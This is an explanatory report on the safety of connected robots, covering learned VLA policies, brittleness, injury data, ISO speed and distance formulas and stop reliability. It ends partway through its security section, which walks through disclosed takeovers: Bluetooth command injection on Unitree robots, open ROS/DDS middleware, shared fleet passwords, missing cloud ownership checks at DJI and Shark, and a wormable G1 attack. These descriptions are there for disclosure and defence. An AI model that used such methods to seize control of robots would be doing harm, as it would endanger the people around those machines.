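# Connected robots around people: how they become unsafe, and how to find the weak points of their learned software before release

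## What a connected robot consists of, and what brittleness means

A connected robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, moves under the control of software, and exchanges data with other computers over wireless links. Vacuum cleaners, hospital delivery carts and humanoid robots can all fit this description. For decades, most robots worked on assembly lines, repeating movements that engineers had specified in advance. A robot in a kitchen meets conditions that nobody listed, so developers increasingly train its software from examples. Both the network connection and the trained software create dangers for people nearby. An outsider may be able to take over the robot through the network, and software that worked well in the laboratory may fail after a small change, such as someone moving a lamp.

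The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body, reports shipments of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, mostly for moving goods, serving guests and cleaning (IFR, 2026). *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026), an IFR press release, gives sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in the same year, up 37%, and lists connection to smart-home systems among the main trends. These figures are only a rough guide to how many robots are in use, because they count sales and come from a sample of 238 suppliers that the IFR does not scale up to the whole industry.

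There are still few humanoid robots. The IFR counted about 7,000 sold in 2025. That total leaves out consumer and military models, and many of the buyers were research institutions or companies collecting training data, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Counterpoint Research, a market analyst, puts shipments at more than 38,000 for the first three quarters of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The two organizations may count different machines, so the difference between their figures is poor evidence of how fast the market grew.

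### From the camera to the motors

As an example, the owner of a one-armed home robot sits on the sofa and asks for a cup. The robot picks the cup up from the table and holds it out.

A camera in the robot's head takes a picture. Sensors in the joints measure the angles of the shoulder, elbow and wrist, and a speech program turns the request into text. All of this goes into the learned policy, which is software trained on data to turn such inputs into a short series of intended movements. A low-level controller converts these movements into motor commands, and the arm moves. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) describes the same path from sensors through model and controller to actuators (the motors and other moving parts).

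The policy in this robot is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large learned model that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements. As *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains, a vision encoder extracts features from the images, a backbone usually built on a large language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into control signals. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) restricts the term to systems that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes those where a language model only picks from a set of ready-made skills. This matters for testing because a tester can examine every skill in a fixed set, but a VLA can output movements that nobody has ever seen.

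Older robots, unlike VLAs, use separate programs for perception, planning and control, a contrast *MANGO* (2026) also draws. When an older robot misses the cup, an engineer can check the perception program's output to see whether it got the cup's position wrong. A VLA merges the image, the words and the joint angles into one internal representation, and there may be no entry in it such as "cup, 40 centimetres ahead" for the engineer to check.

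VLAs also output several movements at once, in a sequence called an *action chunk*. π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, produces chunks of up to 50 movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the policy predicts h actions, the robot carries out the first k, and the policy then runs again on new sensor readings. If the robot carries out 25 actions at 50 per second, then for half a second the arm follows a plan based on an old picture. A hand moving at one metre per second travels 50 centimetres in that time.

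The policies that Agia studies are also partly random. They sample each chunk from a range of plausible ones, so the same picture can lead to different movements on different tries. One successful handover is therefore weak evidence that the policy will succeed again, and testers need many rollouts (complete runs of a policy on a task, real or simulated).

### What the wireless links add

Nothing in that path strictly needs a network if the models fit on the robot's own computer, but the owner connects the example robot to one during setup, using a phone app that sends it the home Wi-Fi password over Bluetooth. The robot then connects over Wi-Fi to the vendor's cloud, the computers that the manufacturer runs or rents. Through the cloud, the owner can be anywhere in the world and tell the robot to fetch a cup, and the manufacturer can send it software updates. Inside the home, the robot exchanges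 messages with other devices in the Internet of Things, which are everyday objects with sensors and a network link. For example, a door sensor signals that someone has come in, and a voice assistant forwards a request from the next room.

These links join the path from camera to motors at different points, which affects how much damage a fault or an intruder can do. The app and the voice assistant supply instructions that the policy still has to turn into movements. A software update can replace the policy, and a remote operator can bypass it and move the arm directly.

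A product with most of these parts is already on the market. In *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced a $20,000 humanoid from the company 1X with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, 5G and a built-in language model. The company planned to start deliveries in 2026 and add abilities through software updates. According to 1X, owners can manage the robot's chores and monitor it through a phone app, and can book a company employee to supervise it remotely during a task it has not learned. The robot can also control devices in the home. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, November 2026) describes a company video in which a NEO head without a body starts a film on a television when asked aloud. Company staff had already connected such heads to the rest of their homes.

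### Safety, security and reliability

Safety means that the robot injures nobody, security means that nobody controls it without authorisation, and reliability means that it does its task every time. A robot that drops a plastic cup on the carpet is unreliable but has hurt no one. A robot that never moves is also safe but unreliable, because it doesn't do its task. If a stranger steers a robot around the flat at night without it touching anything, its security has failed, but it has not injured anyone yet.

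Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) define part of this more formally in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. A *safety property* states that a certain bad event never happens, such as the hand pressing on a person with more than a set force. A *liveness property* states that a certain good event eventually happens, such as the owner holding the cup. One recorded run can disprove a safety property, but no finite recording can disprove a liveness property, because the cup might still arrive after the recording ends. Engineers get around this by adding a deadline, such as 60 seconds, so that a single slow run violates the requirement.

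The aims can conflict. In *The dual aspects of robot safety*, an article from the robot maker Universal Robots, Brandt (2023) compares two robot arms that differ only in their stop function. One halts at a push of 1 newton, roughly the weight of a small apple, and the other at 50 newtons. Brandt assumes, as an admitted simplification, that both stay within the guidelines on injury. The 1-newton arm also halts whenever a loose cable brushes against it. These nuisance stops interrupt production and give annoyed workers a motive to bypass the stop function. If they do, the more sensitive arm becomes the more dangerous one. Brandt offers no data on how often this happens, and Universal Robots has a commercial interest in the argument, but the mechanism is plausible.

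The stop in this example is a *safety function*, a part of the robot whose only job is to prevent injury. Engineers rate such parts by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which Brandt writes must be below one in a million for most industrial uses. At exactly that limit, a single robot running day and night would have one dangerous failure about every 114 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would have one every 100 hours. Brandt calls this figure reliability, but it covers only the stop, not how well the arm does other things, such as holding a cup without dropping it.

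Security updates can also conflict with testing. An update that fixes a hole in the network software may include a new version of the policy, and test results for the old version do not carry over to the new one.

Looking at the robot alone is also not enough to determine whether it is safe. Brandt holds that only the finished application can count as safe or unsafe, and Corso and colleagues similarly define safety properties for the machine and its surroundings together. For example, the same arm movement becomes a burn hazard if the cup is filled with boiling tea.

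### Failure rate and brittleness

To describe those surroundings, testers use *environment parameters*, the numbers that describe a test scene: camera position, lighting, the place of the cup, the speed of the person. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the whole list, and θ₀ for the normal conditions under which the developers trained and tested the policy. The failure rate at θ is the share of rollouts that fail under those conditions:

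P_fail(θ) = failed rollouts at θ ÷ all rollouts at θ, over a large number of rollouts.

We need a written requirement to judge whether the robot has failed, for example that the owner is holding the cup within 60 seconds and the arm never presses too hard.

Brittleness is a large rise in failure rate after a small change in conditions. Mathematically, P_fail rises steeply close to θ₀. The following example uses invented numbers for two imaginary robots and a single parameter, the number of degrees the head camera has tilted from its factory position.

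| Camera tilt | Share of homes | Failure rate, robot A | Failure rate, robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (normal, θ₀) | 50% | 2% | 5% |
| 1° | 25% | 4% | 5% |
| 2° | 15% | 20% | 6% |
| 3° | 10% | 55% | 8% |

Robot A looks better in the factory, where it fails 2 times in 100 and robot B fails 5, but robot B does better in people's homes. Weighting each failure rate by the share of homes gives robot A an average of 0.50 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.10 × 55 = 10.5%. The same calculation gives robot B about 5.5%. Robot A is brittle, and testing only at zero degrees would not have revealed this, however many tests were run.

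The obvious way to measure brittleness is the slope of the curve at θ₀, but that misses most of the trouble here, because robot A loses only two percentage points over the first degree. A better measure is the largest rise anywhere within a chosen distance r of normal:

brittleness within r = the maximum of P_fail(θ) − P_fail(θ₀), over all θ no further than r from θ₀.

Within two degrees, that gives 18 percentage points for robot A and 1 for robot B. Someone still has to choose r and, if there are several parameters, decide how many degrees of tilt are equivalent to a given dimming of the lamp. A sensible r covers the changes that people in an ordinary household cause without noticing, such as a knock from a vacuum cleaner.

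There are good reasons to expect steep rises in real policies. Agia describes VLAs as highly sensitive to the shape, position and appearance of objects, to lighting, and to the phrasing of the instruction. One cause is uneven training data. A policy may have been trained on thousands of examples of one situation and very few of a similar one. Developers cannot easily tell from outside which situations are well covered, so a change too small to notice can put the robot in one that is not. Errors also compound. A slightly wrong movement puts the arm in a posture that the training examples covered less well, which makes the next prediction worse, and by the end of the reach the hand is far from the cup. Only measurement can establish how large the rise is for a particular policy.

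### Finding weak points analytically

Looking for weak points *analytically* means methodically working through the conditions a system may meet and the ways it may respond before the robot is sold, rather than waiting for customers to complain about a fault such as robot A's camera problem. The strictest form of this analysis is mathematical proof. Analysts try to find out whether a failure exists, how often it will happen, and whether anyone can rule it out. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, follows much the same order.

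Falsification tests whether a failure exists by searching for one set of conditions under which the system breaks a written requirement. In the example, a cup dropped at a tilt of three degrees is enough to show that a failure exists. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence that there is none, because it may have missed the conditions that cause one. A falsification program can also return absurd conditions, such as a cup balanced on its handle in the dark. Corso and colleagues therefore describe a variant that looks for the most likely failure, weighing each set of conditions by how often it occurs in the real environment.

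*How often will it happen?* The answer is the average failure rate over all the conditions the robot will meet. It depends on the "share of homes" column as much as on the robot. If only 1% of homes had a camera tilted by three degrees, and the other 9% moved to the zero-degree row, robot A's average would fall from 10.5% to 5.7% without any change to its software. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the developers know where their robots will be used.

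Testing alone cannot rule out failure when the possible conditions are endless. Corso and colleagues describe a practice in which a system counts as safe once "adequate" exploration has found no failure, or once the estimated probability of failure is below an accepted threshold. A system can meet either standard and still have a failure that nobody has found. A proof rules out failure within its stated range because it covers every case there, including those that no tester would think of. But a proof needs a mathematical description of the system, and in 2020 Corso and colleagues judged networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for the available methods.

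Engineers can work around the size of the network by proving something about a smaller program placed between the policy and the motors. If that program caps the speed of the hand near a person, they can try to prove that the cap holds whatever the VLA outputs. The proof applies only to the robot as they described it. If their equations assume an empty hand, for example, the proof doesn't cover an arm carrying a full teapot.

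## How robots injure people, and how safe speeds and distances are calculated

A robot arm can hit someone, crush their hand against a table or cut them with a knife it is holding. A robot on legs can also fall on them. Designers who want people and robots to share a room can make the robot stop before it reaches anyone, or make it move so slowly that touching someone does no harm. Engineers use short formulas to calculate the minimum distance for the first approach and the maximum speed for the second.

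### What the injury records show

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in the national census of fatal work injuries. In 32 of them, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the worker. The census lists 25 of the victims as caught in running machinery and only five as struck by an object. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Deaths have continued since then. In February 2024, a robot arm crushed a worker's chest, according to *Accident Search Results*, a list from the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA. The list comes from a keyword search and also includes a death from natural causes, so it is not a count of robot deaths.

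Stationary and mobile robots tend to injure different parts of the body. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe-injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these, mostly amputating fingers or fracturing bones in the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mainly broke bones in the legs and feet.

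Most injuries are milder. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than medical care and a week off work. Open wounds and bruises made up about 42% of the diagnoses, and crushing injuries 2.5%. But six claims for permanent total disability accounted for about half of the cost. A fifth of all claims came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and at least 19% involved an unpowered robot. Many of these injuries would have happened even if the robots had been slower or gentler.

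Suresh and colleagues classify three quarters of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot. This is weak evidence about modern robots built for contact with people, because the category includes tasks such as welding and the data begin 15 years before the 2016 guidance on collaborative robots. Claims fell by 51% over the two decades, but the researchers could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Their total is also too low, because many very large employers insure themselves and do not appear in the data, and some injured workers never file a claim.

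All of these records cover people at work, so they would not include a child whom a humanoid knocks over at home. Household robots also operate around people with no safety training, including small children and frail adults. The maintenance deaths are still a useful warning, because an owner who frees a stuck gripper is also doing maintenance, probably without a technician's habit of disconnecting the power first.

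### How far away the robot must stop

With *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors track the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot stops when that distance becomes too short. The minimum has to cover everything that can happen between detection and standstill:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts braking, and S_s is its braking distance. C is how far a hand or foot can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

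In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) applied the formula to a KUKA arm whose hand moved at up to 1 metre per second. The arm took 0.10 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to brake. They used the standard human walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 m/s × (0.10 s + 0.43 s) | 0.85 m |
| Robot's movement while reacting | 1.0 m/s × 0.10 s | 0.10 m |
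| Robot's braking distance | 0.5 m/s × 0.43 s | 0.22 m |
| Intrusion before detection | layout prevents it | 0 m |
| Position errors | robot only | 0.0001 m |
| Total | | 1.17 m |

The person's movement accounts for almost three quarters of the total distance. Svarny and colleagues acknowledge that they departed from the specification by using the average speed of 0.5 metres per second for braking instead of the maximum. With the maximum, the distance would be 1.38 metres. They also added 11 to 21 centimetres because they measured between single points, such as the person's wrist and a joint of the robot arm, and both the person and the robot arm extend beyond those points.

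Each additional tenth of a second before braking, whether from a slow camera or a slow network, adds 26 centimetres to the required distance at these speeds. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example of a much faster arm, moving at 5 metres per second, that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100. It therefore needs only 0.236 metres, before allowances for intrusion and the person's position. The paper's braking distance of 5 centimetres looks too small, since an arm that slows evenly from that speed over 100 milliseconds travels 25 centimetres. Correcting this raises the total to about 0.44 metres, which is still well under half of what the slower KUKA arm needs.

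The walking speed is also an assumption. A child running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.59 metres while the KUKA arm reacted and braked, almost twice as far as the adult in the table.

### How fast the robot may touch someone

A robot that hands someone a cup cannot stay a metre away from them. For tasks like this, engineers use *power and force limiting*, which allows contact but keeps the force and pressure below set limits. The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ISO moved them unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025.

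The calculation treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents soft tissue. As the robot pushes in, the tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed. At that moment the force is greatest, and the spring holds the energy of the collision, ½μv². A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest safe speed of the robot relative to the person:

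v_max = F_max ÷ √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_human + 1/m_robot

The quantity μ (mu) is the *reduced mass*, which is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. In the specification, m_robot is the mass of the load plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. The KUKA arm has 23.9 kilograms of moving parts, so without a load its m_robot is 11.95 kilograms.

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the constants for each part of the body. The force limit is 140 newtons for both the hand and the chest. The hand has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms, and the chest has 25 newtons per millimetre and 40 kilograms. These forces apply to sustained pressing. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows twice the force, except on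 the skull, forehead and face. A brief impact therefore gives:

Hand: μ = 0.571 kg, so v_max = 280 ÷ √(0.571 × 75,000) = 1.35 m/s

Chest: μ = 9.20 kg, so v_max = 280 ÷ √(9.20 × 25,000) = 0.58 m/s

The arm is allowed to hit a hand at more than twice the speed allowed for a chest, even though the hand is stiffer, because a free hand is light and moves out of the way. A hand flat on a table cannot move away, so Zanella and colleagues argue that the human mass should count as infinite, which makes μ equal to the robot's mass. For sustained contact, the specification lowers the permitted force but still uses the hand's ordinary mass.

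| Speed limit for the KUKA arm | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Brief impact, person free to move | 1.35 m/s | 0.58 m/s |
| Sustained contact, as in the specification | 0.68 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
| Sustained contact, body part pinned | 0.15 m/s | 0.26 m/s |

For a pinned hand, the specification permits more than four times the speed that Zanella and colleagues' correction would allow. Designers have good reason to use the lower speed wherever a hand could get trapped, because the correction follows directly from the model and 25 of the 41 people whose deaths Layne studied died caught in machinery.

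A robot's tool affects its safe speed because the specification limits pressure as well as force. Svarny and colleagues used a pressure limit of 240 newtons per square centimetre for a brief blow to the chest. If the contact covers one square centimetre, the force limit is 240 newtons and the safe speed falls from 0.58 to 0.50 metres per second. A screwdriver tip touching a tenth of that area would reduce it to 0.05 metres per second, and with a sharp knife practically no useful speed would be safe.

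*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes robots that detect a collision from changes in motor current and then stop, but too late to significantly reduce the initial peak in force. A robot therefore has to be moving at a safe speed before it touches anyone.

The evidence behind these limits is narrow. Zanella and colleagues trace them partly to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until they felt pain. Pain usually comes before injury, so the limits are cautious for similar adults. The Mainz study did not measure impacts, but the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2021) later tested both impacts and pinching on more than 100 people. Neither study establishes what is safe for a toddler.

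### How reliable the stop must be

Both calculations are valid only if the robot slows down or stops when it should. Engineers therefore assign that job to a safety function and calculate its *probability of dangerous failure per hour* (PFH_D). A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it. A fault that makes the robot stop unnecessarily does not count as a dangerous failure.

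Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give an example from Siemens, their employer. An emergency-stop button sends a signal to a safety controller, which opens two contactors, heavy switches that cut the power to the motors. The stop fails if any stage fails, so their probabilities add up:

0.91 × 10⁻⁹ (button and input) + 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ (controller) + 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ (contactors) ≈ 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

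That is one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous running, or one every year and a half in a fleet of 10,000 machines. It is far below the limit of one in a million per hour that Brandt gives for most industrial uses. Ding and colleagues rate the design at performance level e, the highest of five.

The figure for the contactors is so low because engineers know how many times a switch can open and close before it wears out. Using two also helps, since one can cut the power if the other sticks. The calculation includes the share of dangerous faults the system detects by itself, at least 99% in this example, and allows for a single cause disabling both switches.

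PFH_D covers faults in the equipment that performs the stop. It does not cover a person in a camera's blind spot, a speed limit calculated for the wrong tool, or an intruder who turns the function off. The stop must therefore be independent of the rest of the software. When the contactors open, the arm loses power regardless of what the learned policy commands or who controls the robot's main computer. If the stop is only a program on that computer, anyone with full control of the computer may be able to disable it.

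### Where a learned policy strains the calculations

The installer of a factory arm normally knows which tool it carries and how heavy its parts are, but the owner of a home robot with a VLA may ask it to bring a teapot and then a bread knife. Carrying five kilograms would lower the KUKA arm's speed limit for a brief impact on the chest from 0.58 to 0.51 metres per second. The knife would make the pressure calculation unworkable, and neither formula accounts for scalds from boiling tea.

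An installer can also check a programmed path for places where the robot could trap a hand. A VLA can produce a path that nobody has checked, so the robot might trap a hand against any table or wall. If the robot cannot detect which part of the body it might hit, its designers have to assume the most sensitive one, which Zanella and colleagues identify as the face. The KUKA arm's speed limit for contact with the face is 0.13 metres per second, so it would take almost five seconds to move 60 centimetres. Svarny and colleagues read the specification more strictly, as forbidding a moving robot from touching the head at all.

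Higher speeds depend on reliable detection of people. In Svarny and colleagues' experiment, the KUKA arm ran at full speed when nobody was near, slowed to 0.42 metres per second as someone approached, and stopped only if their head came too close. This was the fastest of the arrangements they tested that adapted to a person's position. But the software discarded any body part detected with a confidence below 0.6, since many such detections were false. The robot would therefore not have responded to a person detected only at lower confidence. The researchers point out that neither the camera nor the control program had a safety rating.

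The policy also reacts too slowly to be relied on to stop the robot. If it carries out half a second of movements before processing a new camera image, as in the earlier action-chunk example, the required distance grows by up to 1.3 metres, enough to more than double the 1.17 metres in the table.

A separate speed limiter or presence sensor avoids some of these problems. The distance formula depends only on the robot's maximum speed and stopping time, so it remains valid for unfamiliar movements if something independent of the policy enforces both. A safety filter, which is a program that changes unsafe commands, could do this if it is reliable enough. This kind of limiter still cannot detect whether the robot has picked up a dangerous object, such as a knife.

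### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power usually makes a robot arm on a table safe, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over. For example, a 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by half a metre releases about 290 joules. The contact model's limit for the chest is about 1.6 joules absorbed by the tissue in a brief impact. Only part of the robot's energy would go into a person beneath it, but the total is about 180 times the limit.

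A humanoid therefore has to stop while keeping its balance. If it has one foot in the air when the stop signal arrives, it has to put that foot down first. Braking too hard can also make it fall. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this kind of stop to Stop Category 1, in which a machine comes to a controlled halt before the power goes off. The comparison is imperfect because a standing humanoid falls if it loses power, even after it has halted.

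Researchers built a test cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid with a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone breaks one. A safety controller sent the stop command by radio to the robot, which took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. Their worst-case total from broken beam to standstill is about 1.1 seconds, which seems to include only an ordinary radio delay. With the longest delay the system allows before it stops the robot by itself, the total is nearer 1.3 seconds. In that time a person walks about two metres, which is more than the width of the 3 by 1.5 metre cell.

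The G1 also halted without falling in all 12 trials in which the researchers interrupted the connection. Twelve trials are too few to rule out frequent falls, because a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still pass all 12 more than a quarter of the time. Engineers can calculate a PFH_D for the light curtain and the safety controller, but Ding and colleagues have none for the balancing software, which takes the place of the contactors in the Siemens example. The program that receives the stop command also runs on the robot's ordinary computer, which has no safety rating.

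ISO is writing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. According to the proposal for it, the existing standards for industrial robots did not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for driverless trucks excluded robots that have to balance. The new standard was still a working draft in June 2025. By mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. A German and European project to adopt it began in March 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

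The draft applies to legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robot arms, similarly excludes consumer products (ISO, 2025). For a humanoid in a kitchen, the draft refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

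## How outsiders gain control through Bluetooth, home networks and vendor clouds

The safe speeds and distances calculated above protect people only while the robot keeps to them. An outsider with root access (full control of a computer's operating system) can send commands to the motors and may be able to switch off any software limits. Outsiders often get in because some part of the system accepts a request without checking who sent it.

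A secure system checks who is sending a request (*authentication*), usually through a password or a secret key, and what that sender may do (*authorisation*). If a hotel gives every guest a personal key card but programs every card to open every room, it authenticates its guests but does not authorise them properly.

### Wireless set-up that accepts anyone nearby

A new robot may receive the Wi-Fi password from its owner's phone over Bluetooth. It is a design error for the robot to accept such messages from any device within range, because radio passes through walls and the sender could be in the next flat.

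In September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw of this kind in robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), it affected two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. The robots encrypted their set-up messages with keys built into the software, but Makris had already published those keys in July. The set-up program also ran some of the text it received as commands, an error called command injection, which gave the sender root access. All four models share the same firmware (the software built into a device), according to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, so the same mistake affected them all.

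The demonstration Makris and Finisterre published only restarts the robot. They warned that an infected robot could take over others within Bluetooth range, but IEEE Spectrum describes no test of this. They had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

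Other companies have made the same mistake as Unitree. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) examined the HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot, and the Hypershell X, a motorised frame that people wear to help them walk. Both accepted Bluetooth connections from anyone. The researchers ran 16 different commands on the window cleaner without logging in, including some that controlled its motors and direction. The data sheet for its radio gives a range of about 70 metres. They also found 177 commands in the code of the Hypershell's phone app, including some that control the motors, but they describe the danger to the wearer as only potential.

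The standard remedy is to require an action that only a person standing at the robot can perform, such as pressing a button on its body or scanning a code under a cover. The phone and the robot then agree on a new key, and the robot stops accepting set-up messages from other devices. Owners cannot easily add this protection themselves. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advised Unitree owners to disable Bluetooth and put the robot on an isolated Wi-Fi network, but said they would have to hack the robot "to secure it for real".

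### Middleware that accepts every message

A robot's camera program, learned policy and motor controller exchange messages through middleware, commonly the Robot Operating System (ROS) or its successor, ROS 2. The original ROS lets any program that can reach the network read the robot's messages and send its own. This is reasonable in a laboratory where one team controls every computer, but in a home, a hacked light bulb on the same Wi-Fi could send movement commands to the robot's arm.

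*Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) describes how a team searched the internet for open ROS systems and took over one robot, with its owner's consent, to show that outsiders could read its sensors and move it. The search also found two of the team's own robots, a Baxter and a drone, which nobody had meant to put online. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) records a similar exposure in MiR's mobile robots, whose middleware was reachable through every network connection, including poorly secured wireless ones.

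The same weakness still appears in new products. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes how messages sent without a login over DDS, a messaging system that ROS 2 also uses, could give root access to a Unitree Go2. *CVE-2026-115995* (OffSeq, 2026) lists another critical flaw, a command injection in later Go2 software. The flaw was published in October 2026 and has no known attacks.

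Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without logging in, watch through its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw lets an attacker on the local network cut off the operator and keep them from regaining control. The advisory from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency, lists no fix for these flaws.

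To prevent this, developers can give each program its own key and a list of the messages it may send and read. The camera program could then publish pictures but not motor commands. SROS2, a set of tools that Mayoral-Vilches helped to create, adds such protection to ROS 2. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite other researchers who found flaws in SROS2's architecture, and a team that stole the stored keys and used them to interfere with a self-driving vehicle.

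### One password for the whole fleet

A robot also has to identify itself to the vendor's cloud. The cheapest way is to put the same user name and password into every robot at the factory, but then anyone who extracts them from one robot has them for all the others.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found this in the Neomow, a robot lawnmower from the company Hookii. The server that passed messages between the company and its mowers also still had its default administrator password. The researchers listed 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them, though this does not mean they actually drove someone else's mower. The mower they examined also sent its position unencrypted every 30 seconds.

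They may not have been the first to get in. A computer using a Slovenian internet provider had been connected to the server for 49 days and had downloaded 725 megabytes. The paper does not identify its user, who could have been an intruder, another researcher or someone working for Hookii.

The remedy is to give each robot its own secret key (*per-device credentials*), preferably stored in a chip that can use the key without revealing it. If someone extracts the key from one mower, the vendor can block only that mower. With a shared password, the vendor has to either leave the intruder connected or cut off every mower that has not yet received a new password.

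### Cloud servers that do not check who owns the robot

Giving each robot its own key offers little protection if the server accepts any of those keys for every robot. In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, was trying to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. According to Lichtenberg's *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (2026), the credentials for his vacuum also worked for nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries, giving him access to live cameras, microphones and floor plans. The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) reports that he could also control the vacuums remotely.

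DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the data, which DroneXL (2026) calls true but irrelevant. Encryption stops outsiders from reading data on its way to the server, but Azdoufal had logged in as a genuine customer, and the server did not restrict which vacuums each customer could access.

A server with such rules allows a request only if

(account, robot, action) ∈ permissions

where "permissions" is a list of allowed combinations. If Anna asks to see through her own robot's camera, the server finds that combination on the list. If she asks for her neighbour's camera, it refuses, even though her password is correct.

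DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company found the flaw during a routine internal review in late January. According to DroneDJ (2026), DJI said that two outside researchers later reported it through the company's bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. DJI has since fixed it. TechRadar mentioned a second Romo flaw, still open at the time, that DJI promised to fix within weeks. A later product page, DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, advertises a passcode or a one-time code sent to the owner's phone. Unlike an ownership check alone, a one-time code can stop a thief who has the owner's password.

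Shark vacuums had a similar flaw, even though each one had its own certificate (a digital proof of identity). Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the researcher tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other. On models with a camera, he could also watch live video. Over 24 hours, he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region of Amazon's cloud, and about 674,000 of those devices sent a reply linked to the command feature. These figures give only a rough indication of how many vacuums the flaw might have exposed, because he took control of just one. The manufacturer, SharkNinja, says it "completely addressed" the problem, and the researcher dates the fix to 20 July 2026. Owners did not have to install anything because the company made the change on its servers.

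In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme, who had also found the Go2 flaw, disclosed an attack on Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid that combined an open Bluetooth connection with a missing ownership check. The robot gave any nearby device an encrypted package containing its secret key, which only Unitree's cloud was meant to be able to open. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the cloud opened the package for anyone with a free Unitree account. Together with errors in the robot's own software, this gave Laflamme root access to the computer that controls its walking. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classifies the flaw as missing authentication and rates its severity at 7.7 out of 10.

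Laflamme calls the attack wormable, meaning one hacked G1 can attack the next. He tested this on two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread through a warehouse.

Unitree responded much better than it had in 2025. It added the ownership check to its cloud within about two months of the report and paid Laflamme a $5,000 reward. He praised the company's cooperation. The check blocks the attack as he demonstrated it, but the errors inside the robot need a firmware update. When The Hacker News published *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) on 28 August, it could not confirm that any firmware version fixed them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Laflamme says Unitree released a fixed version on 1 September, but he has not checked whether it works.

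### Updates without a signature

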